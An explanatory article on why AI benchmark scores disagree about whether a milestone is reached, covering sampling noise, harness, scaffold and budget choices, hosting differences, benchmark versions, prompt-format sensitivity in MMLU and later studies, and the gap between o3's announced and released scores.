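# When capability benchmarks disagree about whether an AI milestone has been reached

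## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what AI models can do. A milestone is a stated level of ability, such as answering science questions as well as someone with a doctorate. To decide whether a model has reached a milestone, developers, forecasters and regulators usually choose a benchmark, set a threshold (say 75% of answers correct) and check whether the model's score meets it.

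A model often has both a self-reported score, from its developer, and an independent score, from a run by someone else, and the two can differ widely. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, put the same questions to the same model sixteen times and measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Only Anthropic's figure would meet a threshold of 60%. Epoch's staff suspect that the settings differed, but they cannot tell how, because people who publish scores often leave out how they ran the test.

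Forecasters and bettors protect themselves by agreeing in advance on a resolution source, the page or body whose published figure settles the question, but another careful tester may still get a different figure.

### One science question and one coding task

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. The questions come from GPQA, a larger set by David Rein and colleagues. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

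A program called the harness pastes each of those questions and its four options into a prompt template and sends the result to the model. The harness also fixes the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer. The grader is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. Here it is a few lines of code that find the chosen letter and compare it with an answer key. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point.

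Even this simple procedure leaves choices to the evaluator. When Epoch AI compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond, two prompted the model to think step by step and two did not, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Graders also vary in strictness. Epoch AI's own grader gives no credit unless the answer is in the prescribed format. Under that rule, one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, ten points below guessing, a score that reflects its formatting more than its knowledge of science.

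A coding task involves more components. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from popular Python projects, and the model has to repair the project's code. Because it cannot do this in a single reply, it works inside a scaffold, which is agent software that supplies tools, instructions and a loop in which the model reads files, edits them, runs the program and checks the result. The loop ends when the model submits its work or exhausts its computing budget, a cap on time, attempts or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A test suite then grades the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Anthropic's engineers also call the scaffold an "agent harness", so "the harness" in a leaderboard note may mean either program.

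A score also depends on which tasks were run, and infrastructure problems can limit that. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because of such problems. OpenAI published the result under the benchmark's usual name.

With these parts in view, a milestone verdict has the form

$$\text{score}(\text{model},\ \text{version},\ \text{harness},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{budget}) \;\geq\; \text{threshold}.$$

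"Model" means the model as the tester accessed it, including the company that hosted it and the reasoning effort the tester requested. "Version" is the dated release of the benchmark, which may differ from other releases in its tasks, answers or rules. "Harness" includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the grader. Multiple-choice tests usually have no scaffold. An announcement that a model "passed 75%" usually gives little more than the names of the model and the benchmark, although a change in any of the five arguments can move the score across that threshold.

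Two verdicts on the same model can conflict by chance, even when the tasks and procedures are identical. They can also conflict because the testers followed different procedures on the same tasks, used different versions of the tasks, or used different tests that supposedly measure the same ability. Identifying the cause is useful because the remedy for one does not fix the others.

### Chance

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 77%: given an endless supply of questions like those in GPQA Diamond, it would get 77% of them right. On any 198 questions it will do a little better or worse. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one that chance alone produces. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions:

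$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030$$

For a model with an expected accuracy of 77%, the standard error on a 198-question test is 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 71% to 83%, and a threshold of 75% is well inside it. The model needs 149 correct answers to pass and would average between 152 and 153, but it will fall short about one time in four. If two testers each drew their own 198 questions and ran the model once with identical settings, they would reach opposite verdicts 38% of the time.

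In practice, testers all use the same 198 questions, so their results agree somewhat better than the 3-point figure implies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation: prediction noise, from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions, and data noise, from the benchmark containing one set of questions rather than another equally good one. Only prediction noise affects the difference between runs on the same questions. Wang also proposes a simple statistical model of how a language model's success rate varies from question to question, and finds that it fits well. Under that model, the two sources contribute equal variance, so the standard error of a rerun on the fixed 198 questions is about 2.1 points. If a language model's long-run accuracy on those questions is 77%, two runs will still fall on opposite sides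 of the 75% threshold more than a quarter of the time.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. After sixteen runs, the number Epoch AI uses for most models on GPQA Diamond, prediction noise in the example falls to about half a point, while data noise stays at 2.1. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the milestone concerns the benchmark's own questions or the wider subject. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar ones. In data from 22 models, the agency's statisticians found that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Sixteen runs can be enough to establish whether a model answers three quarters of the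 benchmark's questions correctly. If the milestone was about graduate-level science in general, the tester needs more questions.

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores with its own measurements for eight models and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. If a milestone had been set at 85%, both models would have reached it by their developers' scores and missed it by Epoch's.

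Those models are from 2025, and the leading models now score well above such thresholds. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash second, one point behind, which is a difference of two questions. The ceiling, which is the highest score a fully capable model could be expected to get when some of the tasks are faulty, cannot be much higher. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates the models. On its *GPQA Diamond* page, Vals AI gives saturation as its reason for no longer running the benchmark on new releases.

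Coding tasks take many steps, so chance can affect the result at more points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the same set-up. These models are far behind the current leaders, and the formula above predicts a smaller spread for a model that solves nearly everything. But for both kinds of model, a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence.

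Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the randomness. Results still varied at that setting because model servers process requests in groups and round numbers in ways that differ from run to run. The setting can also change the ability being tested. DeepSWE-preview, another of the three models, averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Miller advises against using temperature zero on similar grounds, adding that it can convert noise that averaging would remove into noise that averaging cannot remove.

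### Different procedures on the same tasks

Repetition is no help against a difference in procedure. It only measures each procedure's result more precisely.

Some differences in set-up are harmless. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got averages between 74% and 80%. A 75% threshold falls inside that range, but results from one unchanged set-up varied about as much, so chance alone can explain the differences. Older models were more sensitive to the wording of a prompt. The choice of scaffold still matters a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that changing the scaffold around one OpenAI model lowered its accuracy on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed that gap.

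A score also depends on what counts as success. In one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. On the same runs, it scored 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough and 15.5% if all five had to succeed. Whether it meets a milestone of "solves half the tasks" therefore depends on the counting rule, which may appear only in a footnote.

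As tasks have become longer, the token budget has become one of the larger influences on a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. Published tests often allow far less; the usual figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, is about 64,000. The team, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also let the models revise and resubmit their answers. AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens, so the verdict on whether models could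 do it depended on the budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, increasing the budget beyond the usual amount did not improve performance.

The institute concludes that a score is one point on a curve, and only a lower bound if the curve is still rising there. A pass on a small budget is therefore good evidence that a milestone has been reached, since more computing seldom takes a success away, but a failure on a small budget may mean only that the tester stopped too soon. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, attempts and budget, can be overdone as well as underdone. In half of the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each submission was correct and let them try again. Many real users can't provide that feedback, so those results show what is possible but may overstate what a customer would get.

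Testers control access to the model less than any other part of the procedure. Anyone may download an open model's weights, the numbers that define it, and many companies host the same model for paying users, in principle selling an identical product. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond with five open models: gpt-oss 120B at each of its three reasoning levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. The testers changed only the hosting company and averaged four runs. If a request still failed after three retries, they marked the question wrong.

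Every model's score depended on which company hosted it. Some hosts rejected requests that arrived too quickly, which affected GLM-4.6 most. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the agreed length. Several enforced a lower limit on length than they advertised. On this test gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to finish its reasoning, so the testers had to drop hosts that did not allow that many. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the reasoning level for gpt-oss correctly to Amazon Bedrock, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want a verdict in the first weeks after a release.

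With four runs per host and a model scoring near 77%, two equally good hosts could differ by about 3 points through chance. Marking failed requests as wrong answers also exaggerates the effect of the host compared with Epoch AI's published leaderboard, where staff normally resolve such errors before reporting a score, though a less careful tester would not. The software interface through which a tester calls the model can matter too. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the industry's standard one.

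*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that testers try a few questions first, compare the results with the developer's published score, and investigate any large discrepancy. This common safeguard is sensible and catches broken hosts. It also makes independent scores slightly less independent than they look, because testers look for a bug when their result is far below the developer's figure but probably stop checking when it matches.

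### Different versions of the tasks

Benchmarks contain mistakes, and scores can change when maintainers correct them. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as graders that checked too little, and released the repaired set as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Either version can therefore show which agent is best, but the choice of version can determine whether an agent reaches a given threshold. An agent that scored 55% on the old tasks might score 67% on the new ones without having improved.

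For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. They removed two of the 8 because all the latest models solved them every time. Removing such tasks lowers the score of every leading model, while the longer time limit tends to raise scores. To keep such changes manageable, the maintainers adopted a version numbering rule. A change in the first number means that testers must run the models again, a change in the second means that they can regrade the stored answers, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. A milestone that names "Terminal-Bench" without a version number therefore has no definite threshold.

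### Different tests of the same ability

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are both treated as tests of coding, but SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to Python projects, while Terminal-Bench includes jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source. If a model clears 80% on the first and not on the second, neither result is wrong, and rerunning or correcting the tests won't make them agree, because the disagreement is about what "can code" means. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they test, and to justify why the chosen tasks represent it. People who declare milestones often do this only after the test, or not at all.

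Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. It can raise the model's score on a public test above its score on an equally difficult private test, and the private score is then the better guide to performance on new problems.

One response is to combine several benchmarks into one number, called a composite index, which reduces the effect of each benchmark's quirks. But somebody still has to choose which benchmarks to include and how much each counts, and the same model can reach a milestone's threshold on one index and fall short on another built on different choices.

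## MMLU and the effect of prompt format

In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, listed Meta's LLaMA-65B at 48.8% on MMLU, although Meta had reported nearly 64%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a knowledge test of 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects, including US foreign policy and college chemistry. With so many questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain a 15-point gap.

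In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the ranking, traces the gap to the harness, the software used to run the test. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, while Meta's team had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley released with the test. Hugging Face's staff found a third harness in HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks, and ran all three on the same eight models.

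### Three programs for one test

All three programs used similar prompts, with five solved examples before each question. The prompt in the original Berkeley code opened with a line naming the subject, then gave the question without a label, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". HELM's prompt was the same except for an extra space and the label "Question:". EleutherAI's program left out the subject line, used the label "Question:" and put "Choices:" above the options.

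The programs differed more in how they read the answer. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The original code looked up the probabilities of just four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the largest as the model's answer. HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's program computed the probability of each complete option, meaning the letter and all the words after it. For an option made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, that is

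$$\log P(\text{option}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and the option with the largest sum won.

Suppose the correct answer is B, and B is the most probable of the four letters, but the model's most probable next token is the word "Zygote". The original code gives a point and HELM gives none. EleutherAI's result depends on the wording of all four options, because its code sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each one. The letter is the first term in each sum, but later terms can outweigh it. Every extra token lowers the total, so a long option is at a disadvantage unless the evaluator divides by length. An option with unusual words is also at a disadvantage.

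The scores, in percent with each model's rank in brackets, were:

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
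| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, trailed LLaMA-65B by 8 points on the original code and led it by 4 on EleutherAI's. Switching from the original code to EleutherAI's lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and Falcon-40B's by 3 but raised Falcon-7B's by almost 10, so no constant correction would have reconciled the two sets of scores. EleutherAI's code scored whole answers, which halved the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 19. Neither program was consistently stricter. At a threshold of 50%, three models passed on the original code and one on EleutherAI's, but at 30%, five passed on the original and all eight on EleutherAI's.

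Hugging Face considered adopting whichever program gave the highest average, on the theory that it would bring out the most ability. But restricting a model to four letters gives it a hint, which may help weak models too much. Many commercial models also don't provide their probabilities. Volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and the company began rerunning every model. This made the scores comparable but didn't settle which way of reading an answer best measures knowledge.

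### Punctuation, wording and the order of options

Researchers then began to measure how much such details could change a score. Their experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, but the later studies build on the experimental designs.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and style of list numbering in prompts. The team applied ten random formats to each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread between the best and worst scores. Across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest was 76. On a task of sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Blind guessing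 would score about 25%, so something was pushing the model towards wrong labels in the first format. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points in a search of 320 formats, and the spread was about 15 points or more on a quarter of the tasks.

A change of format could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the order reversed by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a larger test would only have made two testers using different formats more confident in their opposite conclusions. Testers also couldn't solve the problem by agreeing on one good format, because formats that suited one model often didn't suit another.

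*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects model scores. The team used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and one member removed the faulty paraphrases, which left roughly 200 wordings per task. The main experiment ran up to 16 open models on them. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5's score on comparing the lengths of two words rose from 4% to 70% when the words were in quotation marks.

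Some of the reshuffling in that study must be due to chance. The study tested each wording on only 100 questions, so the standard error on a single score could reach 5 points. That is enough to swap the ranks of closely matched models, but not to produce a jump of 46 points.

In the same data, whether a model reaches a milestone can depend on whether its best or average score is used. On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 74% with its best prompt wording and 17% on average across all wordings, so it would pass a 50% threshold only on its best score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average for developers describing a new model in general. The best score among hundreds of wordings is partly luck, so they advise confirming the winning prompt on new questions.

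In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on more than 20 variations of MMLU and found that models moved by up to eight places in the rankings. Llama-2-7B scored 42% on the normal test, 66% when the correct answer was always option A, and 23% when it was always option D. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the letters A to D, or under cloze scoring, which scores each option as a continuation of the question without showing the model the alternatives.

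Small changes of wording hardly affected the rankings in this experiment. The team removed the subject line from the prompt and, separately, changed "Answer:" to "Correct Answer:". In both cases, the new rankings agreed with the originals at above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means the reverse. This helps explain the case of LLaMA-65B, where the missing subject line was the most visible difference between the prompts but probably contributed little compared with the scoring of whole answers.

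### Bad graders and confused models

A score can fall after a change of format because the model gets more questions wrong, or because the grader marks right answers as wrong. Sclar and colleagues found some evidence of the second cause. A single change of punctuation or spacing moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 24% of cases when the grader required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, but in 11% of cases when it ranked the probabilities of the valid options.

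Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. They compared the usual automatic graders with a judge, another language model that decided whether each written response matched the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when the automatic grader compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

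A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary grader already recognised equivalent expressions, and the rankings were equally stable with or without the judge (0.96 in both cases).

This is good evidence that the older studies overstated how easily models get confused, but the experiment changed both how answers were obtained and how they were graded, so the improvement could come from either. On the multiple-choice tests, the judge graded text that the model wrote, while the older method compared the probabilities of fixed options.

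Results on harder questions also remained less stable. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50 with the judge. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. The overall score can still stay nearly constant if changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

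### Fragile and robust questions

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) examines which questions a model gets right under some test configurations and wrong under others. Twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families answered the same 3,679 questions from MMLU, ARC and two other multiple-choice benchmarks under 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, and the program read the letter or digit that the model wrote. The other two used cloze scoring. A question is robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise.

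On average, 85% of the questions a model answered correctly in the standard configuration were marked wrong in at least one other. The top model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Four models ranked first in at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three questions. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations in two formats that labelled the options with letters, and qwen3-14b won all six that labelled them with digits. Mixtral-8x7b, eleventh of 12 in the standard configuration, ranked first in one of the cloze configurations. Parupudi found that models lost more of their correct answers when the scoring switched between reading a written answer and comparing probabilities than when the format or order of the options changed. This was also the difference between the programs in 2023.

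Parupudi proposes testing a ranking by comparing two models only on questions that are robust for both. The 11 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard each had between 72 and 336 such questions. Five pairs gave identical results, and four differed on a single question. In the other two pairs, each model correctly answered some questions the other missed, but their scores were equal. Parupudi concludes that fragile questions account for almost the entire gap between neighbours, 95.7% on average, and that the order of neighbouring models "is not identified" by their stable answers.

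The fragility is real, but its size depends on a strict test procedure. Models had to answer within eight tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and the program marked any response it couldn't read as wrong. Gemma4-31b scored 88% with plain letter labels and no more than about 60% with digits. It is more likely that many of its responses to the digit version began in a form the program didn't expect than that the model knew so many fewer answers. Parupudi's released records include counts of the unreadable answers, but Parupudi left separating them from wrong answers to future work.

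The test on robust questions also has a built-in bias towards ties. For two models to differ on such a question, one must be right all 26 times and the other wrong all 26 times. Neighbouring models of similar ability will rarely differ this completely. Parupudi argues that fragile questions are not merely the hard ones, because questions that a model always gets wrong count as robust. But a model that guessed independently each time among four options would miss all 26 with probability $0.75^{26}$, or about one in 1,800, so most questions beyond its knowledge would count as fragile. The tie shows that the robust questions are too few and too extreme to separate neighbouring models, not that the models are equally good. Parupudi partly concedes this by calling the tie a small-sample result. Averaging each model's score over all the configurations would be a fairer comparison because it would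 use every question.

The test is still a useful warning to anyone who shortens a benchmark to save money. Testers usually keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 questions that did this best were fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for the whole set.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, from film reviews to GPQA, under 24 configurations that varied the paraphrase, the number of solved examples, the temperature and the amount of junk in the prompt, such as tabs in place of spaces or a random string at either end. For each model and dataset, they computed the share of questions on which all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in that share.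 On the film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the answers agreed on 81% to 94% of questions. Answers were least stable on GPQA, where average accuracy was 45%. On this view, models are sensitive to prompt format because they haven't mastered the task yet, and the sensitivity goes away as they improve.

Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since 24 correct answers to the same question must be identical. The team allows for this by computing how much agreement would arise if every answer had the same independent chance of being right, and the models' answers agreed much more than that. But real questions differ in difficulty, and a model would beat that baseline anyway on a dataset with many very easy questions. Accuracy also doesn't fully determine consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss both scored 94% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger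 gave consistent answers to 78% of them and the smaller to 56%.

Whether a model has reached a milestone depends more on its average score than on the consistency of its individual answers, and the effects on the average were small. The type of junk in the prompt explained at most about half a percent of the variation in scores on any dataset. The published sums of squares imply that it typically shifted the nine models' combined average by about 0.5 points on GPQA, 1.6 on MMLU and 3 on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers. A 3-point shift is small compared with the 2023 figures, but it could still change the verdict when a score is close to the threshold.

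The two 2026 studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they varied different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues never relabelled or reordered the options, and they used one grader throughout. Parupudi varied the labels, the order and the scoring method. Together, the studies suggest that open models now handle odd wording and clutter fairly well, but that changing how the harness obtains and reads the answer can still move a score by tens of points. Even highly accurate models can be affected, since the top-ranked model in Parupudi's experiment had the widest range of scores.

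### How much sensitivity remains

Neither study covers commercial models that reason at length before answering. The best evidence for those models comes from science questions and a law school admission test.

The four public programs for GPQA Diamond that Epoch AI compared are about as varied as the three for MMLU were. (A system message is a standing instruction that precedes the question.)

| Program | Text around the question | Option labels | System message | Default temperature |
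|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Asks for the correct answer; ends with a request to think step by step | (A) | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with "Answer:" and the letter | A) | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Question comes first; ends with a request for the letter | (A) | None | 1.0 |
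| Groq's openbench | As simple-evals, without the request to think | A) | One line describing a helpful assistant | 0.5 |

Epoch AI got averages of 74% to 80% for gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. The differences could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that prompts don't matter, because a real effect of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed on 198 questions.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested whether prompt format affects models' scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 questions from older tests under three prompts: the bare question, a detailed method with the persona of an expert instructor, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both, the statistics ruled out a difference of 2 points or more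 between any two prompts. Two small models that scored about 60% also showed no significant differences, but their data couldn't rule out a 2-point difference.

This is probably because such models reason whether or not the prompt tells them to. In 2023, a request to think step by step could change what a model did before it answered. In Ku's third condition, the visible response was a single letter, but the model had already reasoned before giving it. Turning that reasoning off, which was possible for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, far more than any change of prompt did.

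Even so, whether Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 achieved a perfect score varied with the prompt. On the official test of April 2025, which has 77 questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 100% with the bare question and 98.7% and 96.1% with the other two prompts. DeepSeek-R1 missed one question with the first prompt and none with the others. These differences are well within chance. If the five strongest models had the same accuracy on the new test as on the older questions, their 15 runs should have produced about three perfect scores, and Ku observed three. For any model that gets 97% to 99% of questions right, scoring 100% on a short test is largely a matter of chance.

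Sensitivity to prompts has clearly shrunk since GPT-3.5 showed a median spread of 6.4 points, but these figures can't establish exactly how much. Sclar's team searched 320 formats for the best and worst, which produces a wider range than testing three prompts would. A model at 98% also has almost no room to improve, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are no longer among the leading models. The safest reading is that the prompt changes a strong reasoning model's score by less than 2 points when the model gets most questions right and the grader can find its answers. This doesn't extend to agents that use tools, and the evidence is less settled for smaller open models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the prompting strategy still changed the ranking, although the effect shrank after the evaluators properly shuffled the answer options on one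 benchmark.

A 2-point change caused by prompt format matters more on a large test than on a small one. On GPQA Diamond, rerunning the same prompt already moves the score by about 2 points. MMLU has so many questions that chance moves the score by only a few tenths of a point, so prompt format can be the main source of doubt about whether a model scoring near a threshold has reached it.

The risk grows when somebody chooses the prompt after seeing the scores. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, where contributors may specify their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the rest on their defaults changed the ranks, even with no intent to cheat. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) proposes choosing the answer format for each question to suit the model. That may be good elicitation, but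 two models tested this way are no longer tested under the same conditions. A developer who tries twenty prompts and reports the best result has done something similar. If the model passes by only one or two points, the pass is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a prompt fixed in advance.

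## OpenAI's o3 and its two sets of scores

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The released model scored at least 15 points below the announced figures on two prominent benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1. Changing the prompt shifts a strong reasoning model's score by far less than that.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, which Epoch AI developed with expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. OpenAI's December chart showed o3 scoring 25.2%, against 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) compares that claim with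 the results Epoch published on 18 April, in which the released model scored about 10%. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored higher than o3 on Epoch's test, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles before and after the model's release. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, is a harder set in the same format.

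| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | Not yet launched |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | Not yet launched |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 41% | 1.9% |

The threshold in ARC Prize's competition was 85%. The preview passed it on the larger compute budget but not on the smaller one, and the released model missed it by more than 30 points. Neither model could have won the Grand Prize, which also required an efficient, open-source solution. ARC Prize had predicted in December that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released model scored below 3% on that benchmark.

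Chance can't explain these gaps. The standard error on 100 puzzles is 4 or 5 points, and the 15-point difference on FrontierMath is about four times its standard error. OpenAI testing its own model can't explain all of them either. OpenAI ran the December FrontierMath test itself, but the same independent tester produced all four ARC-AGI-1 scores.

### Causes on record and causes inferred

| Possible cause | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
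|---|---|---|
| Different model | Documented | Documented in general terms |
| Larger budget in December | Documented | Inferred |
| Training on the benchmark | Documented for public puzzles | No evidence; OpenAI agreed not to |
| Different scaffold | Not reported | Inferred |
| Different tasks | Ruled out | Documented |

Even where a cause is documented, nobody has measured how many points it was worth.

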